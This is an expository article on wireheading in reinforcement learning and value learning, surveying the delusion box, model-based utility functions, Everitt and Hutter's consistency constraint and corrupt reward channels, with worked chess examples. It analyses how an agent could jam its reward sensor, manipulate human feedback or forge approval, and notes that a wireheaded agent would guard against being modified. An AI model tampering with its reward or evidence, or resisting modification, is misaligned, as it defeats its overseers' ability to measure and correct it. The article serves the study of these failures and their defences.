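# Limits of value learning as a defence against wireheading in reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning

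## Wireheading and the idea of learning values instead of maximising reward

Wireheading occurs when an artificial agent interferes with how its reward is measured or transmitted, so that the reward it receives no longer reflects what its designers wanted to measure. The term goes back to an experiment that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a button to send a current through an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the rats became so addicted that they forgot to eat and sleep. In computing, the problem arises in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One proposed defence is value learning, in which the agent treats rewards, demonstrations or human feedback as evidence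 about what people want, and then pursues that rather than the signal itself. Whether this removes the reason to tamper depends on how the agent learns and what can go wrong with its evidence.

### Why a capable reward maximiser gains by seizing the signal

At each step of reinforcement learning the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A reward, which is a single number, comes with the new state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state (or a probability to every action). The return is the sum of the rewards, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks the later ones:

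G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, that is, the highest average over everything that chance may do.

Textbook problems stipulate the reward, but a deployed system needs physical machinery to produce it, which can include people, sensors, a program, and the channel between the program and the agent. Everitt and colleagues call this machinery the reward process. They distinguish the observed reward, which the process outputs, from the true reward, which the designers intended. If the agent acts in the same world that contains the reward process, its actions can affect the process as well as the task.

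Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a chess program that gets reward 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For a moderately capable program the scheme works, since playing better is the only way it has of raising the number. A far more capable program can find another way, which is to alter its own sensor so that the sensor always reports a win. The formula for its choice shows why. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

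V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(r | s) · r,

where the sum runs over the states s that may follow and the rewards r that may arrive. The position on the board counts only through its effect on r. A lost game with a sensor stuck at 1 is worth exactly as much as a won game, and against a strong opponent it is much easier to bring about.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, turn the intuition into a short proof. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a tampering action is available in every state and always yields an observed reward of 1, and that honest work yields an average reward of at most c, which is less than 1. With a discount factor of γ, tampering forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can achieve. One step of honest work followed by the best possible continuation is worth at most c + γ/(1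 − γ). Tampering is therefore better by at least 1 − c, which is positive whatever the discount factor.

The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. It does not cover tampering that takes effort, works only in some states, or is noticed and reversed by an overseer, nor does it cover tasks that honest work can complete for full reward every time. Africa and Ting tested two small language models, which inflated their self-assigned grades once the grade became the reward. This case fits the assumptions closely because a model can always give itself a higher grade.

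### The delusion box

Five years before the chess example, Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, posed the problem for the most capable kind of agent known in theory. Their agents are modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learner that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and then plans optimally. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for showing what an agent would do if its skill were not a limit.

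Between the environment and the agent Ring and Orseau place a delusion box, a device that can rewrite each observation before the agent receives it. Every action now has two parts, an ordinary act in the world and a small program d for the box. The environment sends an observation e, and the agent sees

o = d(e).

At the start d leaves everything unchanged. But a reward maximiser receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to output reward 1 for ever. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward that it expects from honest behaviour if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p · r̄ + (1 − p), which generously grants full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

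p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work has to be two-thirds sure that the box works before using it, and an agent that expects 0.9 has to be about 91 per cent sure. These thresholds offer little protection because exploration can push p as close to 1 as one likes, as Hibbard notes when he restates the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to estimate p well.

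Agents that don't maximise reward can also wirehead. Ring and Orseau consider a goal-seeking agent, whose utility is 1 when its observations show the goal reached. It also uses the box if faking those observations takes fewer steps than earning them and it gives the box enough credence. A prediction-seeking agent programs the box to send a stream that it can predict perfectly. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, built to seek observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from a stream it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau see this as a reason to favour the knowledge-seeking design. Hibbard replies that its utility function is very specialised, and that designers need a method that suits the variety of agents people will want to build.

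A wireheaded agent is not necessarily harmless. A reward maximiser has to falsify only its reward, so it can leave the rest of its observations intact and still see the world. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case where the only alternative program is a dull one that receives zero reward, the reward maximiser's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to keep its own code unchanged. Once its reward is secure, it only has to guard against anyone who might modify it.

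### Hibbard's agent: utility over modelled states

Every agent that falls for the box computes its utility from observations. Hibbard's remedy is to compute it from a model of the world. He starts from ordinary experience: his dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and what he cares about is their condition in that mental picture rather than anything he currently sees or hears. His agent works in two steps. Given its history h of actions and observations, it first picks the model q that best explains the history,

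λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) · ρ(q),

where the prior ρ(q) favours shorter programs. It then works out how probable each possible sequence z of hidden states is under that model, and averages utility over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z).

Everitt and Hutter simplify the idea to a single step, V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(s). Unlike the reward maximiser's formula, this one does not include the reward r. For the chess program, winning positions on the board now have utility 1, and a stuck sensor does not create a winning position.

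This explains why the agent has nothing to gain from the box, but Hibbard wants the agent to actively avoid it. In his first example, three hidden on-off variables follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them deviates from it 1 per cent of the time. The agent can observe two of the variables or use a delusion box to overwrite what it observes, and it scores 1 whenever it correctly matches the third, which it cannot see. To do this, it needs fresh information about the other two. While the box is on, the agent could miss a deviation at each step, so its estimate becomes less reliable and its expected utility falls. In another example, the agent has to predict a variable it can observe, and it averages 0.875 with the box off and 0.5, which is chance level, with the box permanently on.

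So the protection comes from the agent's need for information and ends when the agent no longer needs any. Hibbard grants that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. It then has no reason either to avoid the delusion box or to enter it.

Hibbard also acknowledges, and Everitt and colleagues later complain, that two examples do not amount to a general proof. The larger difficulty is that the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They can only supply a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and rely on the agent to find something in the learned model that matches it. The agent may find no match, or several. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the approach requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad one will have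 simpler and worse problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair reply to the objection about accuracy, but it does not help with a utility function that itself assigns high value to deluded states.

### Dewey's agent: learning the utility function

Hibbard's agent needs someone to specify what is good. Everitt and Hutter point out that this may be hard for vague goals such as making people happy, and harder when the agent's internal representation is a neural network that its designers cannot read. Reward avoids both problems because a person can give more of it when the result is better.

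Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had already proposed an agent that would learn its utility function. His objection to reinforcement learning was that it yields agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. His agent instead holds a pool of candidate utility functions U, with a probability for each that depends on what the agent has observed. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the action with the highest value of

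V(a) = Σ P(h | a) · [ Σ P(U | h) · U(h) ],

where the outer sum runs over complete future histories h of actions and observations, and the inner sum over the candidates U. The agent thus judges each possible future by the utility functions that it would consider probable if that future came about.

*Value learners and wireheading*, a commentary on Dewey's paper on the web forum LessWrong, shows why this matters with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. The drone considers both places equally likely and can ask where the customer is. A correct delivery has a utility of 1, and asking reduces the total by 0.1. Under the drone's current equal mixture of utility functions, going straight to either place scores 0.5 and asking first scores 0.4. Dewey's formula instead uses the beliefs the drone will have after asking, under which asking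 first scores 0.9, so the drone asks.

The commentary adds that the expression in square brackets depends only on h, so it is itself one fixed utility function over histories. Such an agent cannot wirehead in the usual sense, because its updating rule is part of an abstract definition, not a physical component it could tamper with. But its histories consist of actions and observations, as they did for Ring and Orseau's agents, so if the rule's P(U | h) gives falsified observations as much weight as accurate ones, the agent may still choose the delusion box.

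Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a concrete way of learning the function from people's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour; IRL starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. The method assumes that the person under observation is pursuing some reward function R, more or less competently. In its Bayesian form it then weighs the candidates by

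P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) · P(R),

and the machine plans with the result. A program that watched enough games between strong players could infer that checkmate is worth having, although nobody ever sent it a score. The demonstrations still reach the program through sensors, however. Everitt and Hutter warn that a straightforward IRL agent may want to modify its sensory input so that the evidence points to a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

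### Where an agent can interfere

Wireheading is one kind of reward hacking, the wider term for any way of getting high observed reward without the intended result. In 2016 a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop through the same three targets for points instead of finishing the race. This was reward hacking but not wireheading, because the score counter worked as its makers had built it. Africa and Ting reserve "wireheading" for manipulation of the measurement itself, because the remedies differ. A badly chosen measure needs to be replaced with a better one, but if the agent can alter the measurement, the system has to be designed so that the agent cannot, or would not, do so. The distinction is not always clear. Africa and Ting's example of reward hacking is a robot gripper that placed itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to hold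 the object. This could equally be described as interfering with the camera's evidence.

An agent can tamper with its reward in three ways. First, it can alter the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves in the game, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. Second, an agent can leave the program alone and falsify the program's inputs, so that a sound reward function evaluates a false picture of the world. Everitt and colleagues include the delusion box in this category. Third, an agent can manipulate the human feedback that trains or updates the reward function. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and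 works out how to write its own update, with a reward function that is always at its maximum.

Everitt and colleagues treat feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering, since both leave the agent with the wrong reward function. Feedback tampering deserves separate attention in value learning because a value learner needs signals from people, who are part of the world it acts on, even if it has no fixed reward program to attack.

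### Evidence that the agent can steer, and evidence that misleads it

Value learning rests on the hope that an agent which uses a signal only as evidence has no reason to corrupt it. Someone who wants a warm house gains nothing by holding a match under the thermometer, and can no longer use it to tell when to light the stove. Similarly, an agent that aims at what people want, but does not yet know what that is, should prefer an accurate signal to a falsely favourable one. Hibbard's examples show this working for a utility function that the designers fixed in advance. When the agent is still learning the utility function, this reasoning can fail in two ways.

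One is an incentive failure, in which the agent stands to gain by steering the evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, traces this to a difference between learning facts and learning values: an agent that is learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to acquire others and how likely it is to manipulate the process. For example, the chess program might be unsure whether people want it to beat a grandmaster or merely to finish its games, which is far easier. If it can induce people to say that finishing is enough, a careless learning rule will give it a higher expected score for doing so. Armstrong holds that the problem is fully solvable for agents that work with probabilities over utility functions, but the solution has to be designed in, because deciding to learn values does not provide it. The LessWrong commentary proposes a quick test, which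 is to ask whether pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains would have positive expected utility for the agent. If it would, the design has a problem, even when the agent's only job is to flag pictures.

An information failure can occur even when the agent has no incentive to tamper. The evidence is wrong for some other reason, and the agent treats it as accurate and competently pursues the wrong goal. Suppose that a fault in the scoring software reports a win whenever the black queen stands in a corner. A chess program that learns values from these reports will infer that people want queens in corners, and will put them there without tampering with any sensor. Removing incentives to tamper would not prevent this. Everitt and Hutter exclude this case by assuming that the reward arrives intact unless the agent deliberately chooses to delude itself. They call the assumption very natural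 because practitioners already assume that the agent receives the reward they send. A broken sensor or an outsider's interference with the channel would violate it.

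## Value reinforcement learning with a consistency constraint

Everitt and Hutter call their design value reinforcement learning because it is value learning with an ordinary numerical reward as the evidence. Treating the reward as evidence changes almost nothing by itself, and the agent still has the same reason to tamper as a reward maximiser. The protection comes from an added rule, which forbids an action if the reward the agent expects to see afterwards differs from the reward it thinks the situation deserves. This rule removes the incentive to tamper in the narrow setting they analyse. Outside that setting, it can forbid actions that involve no tampering or allow ones that do.

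### Two beliefs about reward

The agent takes a single action a, which leads to a state s. A principal, meaning the person or program that judges the result, has a utility function u* and gives the state its true reward, u*(s). In the chess example the principal is a referee who awards 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent does not see the referee's number. It sees

r = d(u*(s)),

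where the delusion function d describes what the sensor does to the number on its way to the agent. In an undeluded state, d returns its input unchanged. If the program has jammed its sensor so that it always reports a win, d returns 1 whatever the referee decides. Everitt and Hutter count d as part of the state. A state therefore has two parts: an inner state (the board and the rest of the world) and a delusion (the condition of the sensor).

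The agent does not know u*, and it holds two separate beliefs. Belief B is about what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r there. Any reinforcement learner that plans with a model of the world has a belief of this sort. Belief C is about what is worth having. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and since each candidate assigns one definite reward to each state, the probability that state s deserves reward r is

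C(r | s) = Σ C(u) · [u(s) = r],

where the sum runs over the candidates and the bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

The two beliefs differ when the sensor is jammed. The agent knows that a jammed sensor reports 1, so B(1 | s) is close to 1. But if it doesn't know which positions count as wins and considers three possible rewards equally likely, C(1 | s) is only 1/3.

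When a reward arrives, the agent updates its belief about the candidates by Bayes' rule:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s).

This formula uses the observed reward where, strictly, it should use the true reward, which the agent never sees. Everitt and Hutter justify the substitution afterwards by arguing that an agent with no incentive to delude itself will not do so, and that the observed and true rewards will then be equal. This argument requires the assumption that delusion only ever happens deliberately.

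The value of an action averages over everything that the agent is unsure about:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s),

summed over states, rewards and candidates. Like Dewey's agent, this one judges an outcome by the utility functions that it will believe in once the evidence is in.

### Without the constraint, the learner is a reward maximiser

After the update, the only candidates left are those that assign exactly r to the state. All of them agree that the state is worth r, so their weighted average is r too:

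Σ C(u | s, r) · u(s) = r.

Putting this into V(a) leaves

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r,

which is the formula for an ordinary reward maximiser. Learning about u* makes no difference to what the agent does. (The equality needs at least one candidate that could explain the reward. If no candidate assigns r to the state, the update divides zero by zero.)

In an example from Everitt and Hutter, the chess program can either reach a neutral position or lose, and can manipulate its sensor in any way in both cases. It considers two utility functions, both of which give a neutral position a value of 0. A loss is worth −1 under u₁, the true function, and 1 under u₂. The program gives u₁ a probability of 2/3 and u₂ a probability of 1/3, so losing without tampering with the sensor has an expected utility of 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3. A sensible program would therefore choose the neutral position.

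Now let the program lose on purpose and jam its sensor at 1. It is certain to observe a reward of 1. Since u₁ assigns −1 to a loss, this observation rules u₁ out, and the updated probability of u₂ is

(1/3 · 1) / (2/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1) = 1.

Under u₂ the loss is worth 1, so losing with a jammed sensor has value 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. The program therefore deliberately loses, fakes the reward, and infers from the faked reward that the referee wanted it to lose. It has manipulated its evidence to favour the less likely utility function because that function is easier to satisfy.

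The trick works only if the program loses. Neither candidate gives a neutral position a reward of 1, so a faked 1 there would be inconsistent with both.

### The constraint and the proof

Everitt and Hutter add a rule. The agent may take an action only if, for every reward r and for every state s that has a positive probability of following,

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

They call such actions consistency preserving, and the agent takes the one with the highest V(a). Losing with a jammed sensor is not consistency preserving, because B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is 1/3.

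The rule is attractive because the designers only have to query the agent for two probabilities and compare them. They do not have to foresee which sequences of movements might damage a sensor, or work out whether the agent thinks its sensor is intact from an internal representation they may be unable to read.

The proof that the rule works is short. Take any permitted action and any state that may follow it, and average the agent's updated belief in a candidate u over the rewards that it expects to see:

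Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r)
= Σ C(r | s) · C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s)
= C(u) · Σ [u(s) = r]
= C(u).

The first step uses the constraint to replace B with C, and the last uses the fact that u assigns exactly one reward to s. On average, then, the agent expects its belief in u to stay where it is. Substituting this into the value formula gives

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s).

The observed reward no longer appears in the quantity the agent maximises. The agent ranks the outcomes of permitted actions by how valuable the resulting state of the world is under its present beliefs about value, so falsifying the reward cannot raise an outcome's rank. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the agent avoids wireheading in the same sense as an agent with a fixed utility function over states, such as Hibbard's.

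Everitt and Hutter explain why an agent that maximised this last formula directly, though simpler to build, would go wrong once it acted more than once. If C(u) never changed, the agent would learn nothing. If C(u) changed after every reward, the agent's goal would change slightly at each step, giving it a reason to stop its later selves from learning, in the extreme case by removing its own ability to learn. The constrained agent judges outcomes by its future beliefs, so it doesn't have this incentive. However, this advantage applies to sequences of actions, and the theorem covers only one action followed by one reward, after which the agent has no decisions left for its learning to affect.

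### Conservation of expected ethics

*Motivated Value Selection* describes a precursor of the result that the average belief does not change, which Armstrong called conservation of expected ethics. He modelled it on the fact that someone who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect an observation to move a belief in a particular direction, because anyone who expected that should have moved the belief already. In Everitt and Hutter's example, deciding to look in a fridge should not change my belief about whether it contains milk, though seeing the milk should. An agent that deludes itself decides to look while holding a picture of milk in front of its eyes.

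Armstrong shows what happens without the principle. His agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and it can either bake one cake or kill three people. It can ask which is right, and it already knows the answer will be cake. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values remain evenly split, and killing three people has an expected score of 0.5 · 3 = 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask, and kills three people. The principle rules this out because the agent knows in advance that asking would raise its belief that it ought to bake cakes from 0.5 to 1.

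A consistent Bayesian reasoner can behave like this. *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified*, a post by Armstrong on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a child who suspects that its parents would forbid it to take a cookie, and therefore takes one without asking. The child may value leaving the cookie at 0, taking it unasked at 1 and taking it against orders at −1. Those values are coherent, and the child is acting rationally on them. The conservation of evidence holds only for facts that do not depend on one's own decisions, such as how many pulsars the galaxy contained last year. For the child, whether taking the cookie is wrong depends on whether it asks. Probability theory alone therefore does not enforce the principle, which has to be added to the agent's design as a separate requirement.

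Armstrong applies the consistency demand to the agent's beliefs, so an agent that can foresee the answer "cake" should already value cake. Everitt and Hutter use it to filter actions. If their agent foresaw an honest answer that its beliefs about value had not yet taken into account, the filter would stop it from asking. They avoid this by assuming that B and C agree in every undeluded state, so their approach depends heavily on that assumption.

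Armstrong also found that his first version of the principle was too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but one of the other, and will find out which is easier to make before it acts. A reliable source is about to say that the moral option is the harder one. The agent's belief that each option is the moral one is 0.5 before the statement, and by symmetry its expected belief is 0.5 afterwards, so the principle holds. But its expected utility falls from 1.5 to 1, so it would prefer not to listen. Armstrong's stronger version requires the expected belief to stay the same given any fact. He doubts whether anyone knows how to build an agent that satisfies this version, and suspects it may be too strong to be useful. Everitt and Hutter's condition lies between the two versions. It holds separately for each state that may follow the action, so it covers any fact recorded in that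 state.

### Delusions that pass the test

Everitt and Hutter return to the two-candidate chess example to illustrate the constraint. They state that two delusions, a sensor stuck at 0 and a sensor that swaps 1 and −1, satisfy the constraint with either action because both preserve the relative likelihood of the evidence. By their own definition, this is wrong for the losing action. The program assigns probability 2/3 to the referee awarding −1 for a loss and probability 1/3 to the referee awarding 1. A sensor that swaps the signs will therefore show 1 with probability 2/3, while C(1 | s) is 1/3. The table gives the same calculation for each case.

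| Action and sensor | Reward the program expects to see (B) | Reward it thinks the state deserves (C) | Permitted? | V(a) without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 for certain | 0 for certain | Yes | 0 |
| Loss, honest sensor | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | Yes | −1/3 |
| Loss, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 for certain | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No | 1 |
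| Loss, sensor stuck at 0 | 0 for certain | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No | Undefined: no candidate fits |
| Loss, signs swapped | −1 (1/3) or 1 (2/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No | 1/3 |

The last row matters most. Everitt and Hutter give a value of −1/3 for losing with any of the delusions they list, but if the rule allowed the swapped sensor, the value would be 1/3. That is more than the value of the neutral position, so the program would lose on purpose. The rule as written forbids the swap, so their conclusion that the program tries not to lose still holds despite the error. In the neutral position, the rule allows both delusions because each maps 0 to 0, and they do no harm there.

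The swap is no longer harmless if the program assigns equal probability to the two candidates. It then expects 1 and −1 with probability 1/2 each, with or without the swap, so the swap passes the test. V(a) is 0 either way, so the program has no incentive to swap the signs or to avoid swapping them. If it swaps them and loses, the referee awards −1, the program observes 1, and it then assigns probability 1 to the wrong utility function.

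Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, raised the same difficulty for the principle itself. An agent that learns from people's answers could decline to ask, ask casually or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other, or a robot that works out what they were going to say and rewires them to say the opposite. All five options conserve expected ethics. The last is the swapped sensor again, with a person's brain in place of the wire. Random rewiring corresponds to a sensor that ignores the referee and draws its report from the program's own prior, which leaves every average intact and makes the evidence worthless. (Delusions in the 2016 model are fixed functions, so the randomness would have to come from something that the agent's description of the state leaves out.)

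Everitt and Hutter concede in a footnote that an agent can delude itself through a permitted action, but reply that it has no incentive to do so and is unlikely to do so by accident. They argue that in most realistic cases tampering takes deliberate effort, which the agent could put into something else. This seems right for jamming a sensor, but less so when an action the agent takes for other reasons happens to disturb its evidence.

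They also argue that changing a signal can never make it more informative, and expect the agent to prefer better information. But in the one-shot setting the value formula contains no term for information. Even with one, the argument would not rule out the swap, which destroys no information because anyone who knew of it could reverse it. The swap misleads this agent because the agent's update rule treats every reward as if it were unaltered.

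### The 20-state experiment

Everitt and Hutter checked their result in a small simulation. Each of its 20 states combines one of five inner states with one of four delusions: none, a reversal of sign, a sensor stuck at −3, or a sensor stuck at 3. Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3. The ten candidate utility functions are built from constants, straight lines and sine waves, and the simpler ones have higher prior probability. The agent acts by choosing which state to be in.

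An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent first worked out C(u) to high precision from its reward forecasts in two states that the experimenters had told it were undeluded. It then chose among the permitted states, which were all undeluded under most parameter settings. Even sign reversal usually failed the test, because the prior was not symmetrical.

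This confirms the algebra, but it is little evidence that the method would work elsewhere. Everitt and Hutter constructed B from the candidates and from the correct description of each delusion, so B and C agreed in undeluded states by construction. The agent also knew exactly which state each action would produce. Both conditions are hard to meet outside a toy model.

### What the proof needs

The rule depends on B and C agreeing wherever the sensor is intact. It blocks honest actions if they disagree in an honest state and permits tampering if they agree in a deluded one. Everitt and Hutter consider two ways to ensure this agreement.

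One option is to start from C, describe how each state distorts the reward, and derive B from C and that description. They regard this as unrealistic because designers don't have such a description. If they did, they could skip the constraint and tell the agent to maximise the true reward as estimated from the observed one.

The other is to start from B, which a model-based learner has anyway, and extract C from states where the designers are sure that the sensor is intact, perhaps because they ran or simulated the agent there under supervision. In each such state the candidates' probabilities must reproduce the forecast,

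B(r | s) = Σ C(u) · [u(s) = r] for every r,

and this is a system of linear equations for the unknown C(u), which the designers can solve exactly or by least squares. In the chess example, a single honest loss settles the matter. The program forecasts −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, and these are the probabilities of u₁ and u₂. A neutral position would be no help, as both candidates assign it 0. In general the designers need at least as many states as the number of candidates divided by the number of possible rewards, and more if the candidates often agree. With ten candidates and seven rewards, two well-chosen states were enough in the simulation.

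A mistake about which states are undeluded can make the constraint ineffective. Suppose that the designers calibrate the chess program on a lost game without noticing that the sensor is stuck at 1. The program predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, and the equations give C(u₂) = 1. From then on, B(1 | s) and C(1 | s) are both 1 for a loss with a jammed sensor, so the constraint permits the program to jam the sensor, which it was meant to prevent.

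Even with perfect calibration, the set of permitted actions may be empty, although Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action qualifies. The rule has to hold in every state that has a positive probability of following the action, however small. A cautious learner assigns some probability to almost everything, and AIXI is designed to do so. Suppose the program assigns a one-in-a-million probability to its sensor jamming at 1 during an honest loss. In that state B(1 | s) is 1 and C(1 | s) is 1/3, so the action is forbidden. If every action carries some such chance, every action is forbidden.

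Everitt and Hutter suggest that the condition might hold on average over the states instead of in each one. Averaging alone would not be enough, because a one-in-a-million chance of a stuck sensor still raises the average forecast of a 1 slightly above 1/3, and the rule requires equality. The designers would also have to tolerate small differences. With rewards between −1 and 1, shifting probability δ from the lowest reward to the highest raises the value of an action by 2δ, so a small tolerance permits only a small gain from tampering in a single step. Everitt and Hutter leave open how far the theorem holds under such approximations. This may be the most important question in practice, because no learned model will satisfy the equation exactly.

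The same issue arises if the evidence is human behaviour instead of a numerical reward. To cover inverse reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter let r stand for a human action and let C(r | s, u) be the probability that a person with utility function u would take that action in state s. They expect the construction to carry over, and the averaging step in the proof does, because it requires only that the probabilities of the possible actions add up to 1. But C now contains a theory of how people act on their preferences. If that theory is wrong, its predictions will differ from the agent's forecasts even when the agent hasn't interfered with anything, and the constraint will treat ordinary human behaviour as a sign of tampering.

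### Utility functions that value the faked signal

The theorem shows that the agent cares only about the state. But the condition of the sensor is part of the state, and a utility function can assign value to it. Everitt and Hutter call the resulting problem direct wireheading: the agent tampers because a candidate utility function values the tampering itself, with no need to shift the evidence from one candidate to another. Their example is the function

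u_RL(s) = d(u′(s)),

which takes some ordinary judgement u′ of the state and passes it through whatever the sensor does. In effect it values the number on the sensor. A state with the sensor stuck at 1 has utility 1 by this standard, regardless of what is on the board. An agent that optimises a function of states can thus be an ordinary reward maximiser in disguise.

Evidence cannot rule out this candidate. If u′ is the true utility function, u_RL predicts every reward the agent will ever observe, whether or not the sensor is accurate, while u′ predicts only the accurate rewards. As long as the sensor works, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior.

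A single sensor fault can upset that balance. Suppose that the chess program gives the true function u₁ a probability of 0.99 and the version of u_RL built on it a probability of 0.01. At first the constraint does not allow the program to jam the sensor, because for a loss with a jammed sensor C(1 | s) is 0.01 while B(1 | s) is 1. Then the sensor glitches once and reports a lost game as a win. The true function assigned −1 to that state, so the update rule cuts its probability to zero and raises that of u_RL to 1. If the program carries this belief into its next game, jamming the sensor satisfies the constraint and is worth 1. Only Everitt and Hutter's assumption about deliberate delusion excludes such a glitch.

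One remedy is to allow only candidate functions that depend on the inner state and ignore the sensor. Any mixture of these functions also ignores the sensor, which eliminates direct wireheading. But whoever writes them has to specify which part of the agent's representation describes the sensor, and the consistency constraint was attractive because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

Everitt and Hutter therefore look for utility functions that depend only slightly on the sensor. If tampering can change the utility of a state by at most ε, it can change the value of an action by at most ε. One way to construct such a function is to write the state as a long string of bits, score every short stretch of it by the same rule, and add up the scores. A sensor that occupies a small part of the string can then affect only a small part of the total. This requires the representation to have a layout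 similar to the real world's, and the principal to care about all parts of the world about equally. It might suit a principal who wants happy people everywhere, but not the chess referee, who cares about 64 squares. Everitt and Hutter offer the construction tentatively, and add that the problem may be minor if functions like u_RL start with a low enough probability.

### Extending the test to sequences of actions

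*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) extends the idea to agents that act and learn repeatedly. A separate component of the agent, the reward predictor, learns a reward function from data that people supply. The predictor may be naive, treating all the data it receives as reliable. In one scenario, a program runs a city's water, traffic and budget and learns citizens' preferences from a web form. The program discovers that it can fill in the form itself and approves all its own decisions, and its responses gradually outweigh the citizens'.

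The remedy, which they call corruption detection, applies to whole policies. For each candidate reward function R, it compares what the predictor believes now with what the agent expects the predictor to believe later if it follows the policy:

P̂(R | data so far) = Σ P(new data | policy) · P̂(R | data so far and new data).

Here P̂ is the predictor's belief and P is the agent's own. The agent may follow a policy only if the two sides are equal for every R. The city program would fail this test because it can foresee that filling in the form will make the predictor more confident that citizens approve of whatever the program does.

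Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this test gains nothing by corrupting data just to mislead the predictor. The proof compares two policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities but different training data, and shows that the agent values them equally. Everitt and Hutter call such a comparison somewhat contrived, since an agent with better data would normally use it to act differently.

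When the agent takes a sequence of actions, the test can again rule out every policy. If the agent can predict exactly what the predictor will learn, any policy that teaches the predictor something moves its belief in a direction known beforehand and fails the test. The test therefore cannot distinguish an honest question with a foreseeable answer from manipulation. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief with what the predictor would come to believe under some default policy. This is close to testing whether the learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent's choice of actions can shift the process's expected conclusion.

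Alternatively, designers can merge the two components into a single Bayesian reasoner. Both sides of the equation are then equal for every policy by the laws of probability, so the test is unnecessary. However, full Bayesian reasoning is often infeasible to compute, and engineers prefer to build systems from separate parts. Everitt and Hutter are unsure which design is easier to build, and they later marked their whole report as superseded by *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

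Neither design can tell a good outcome from a corrupt one if the reward is its only evidence. A merged reasoner with no incentive to corrupt its data may still prefer a course of events that scores well on corrupted data, because a faulty sensor can produce the same high reward as good work.

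## Treating a corrupt reward as evidence

An agent can receive a false reward by accident. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that steps into the shower, where the water short-circuits its reward sensor and makes it report the maximum reward. Everitt and Hutter's consistency constraint relied on the assumption that such accidents do not happen. The 2017 paper drops that assumption and examines how well an agent can do if it pursues only the true reward and uses the observed reward as evidence about it. Such an agent can do as badly as one that maximises the observed reward, unless it has some way to check one reading against another.

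### Regret in true reward

Everitt and colleagues start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, and add a corruption function C. They call the result a corrupt reward Markov decision process. State s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and the agent observes

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s)).

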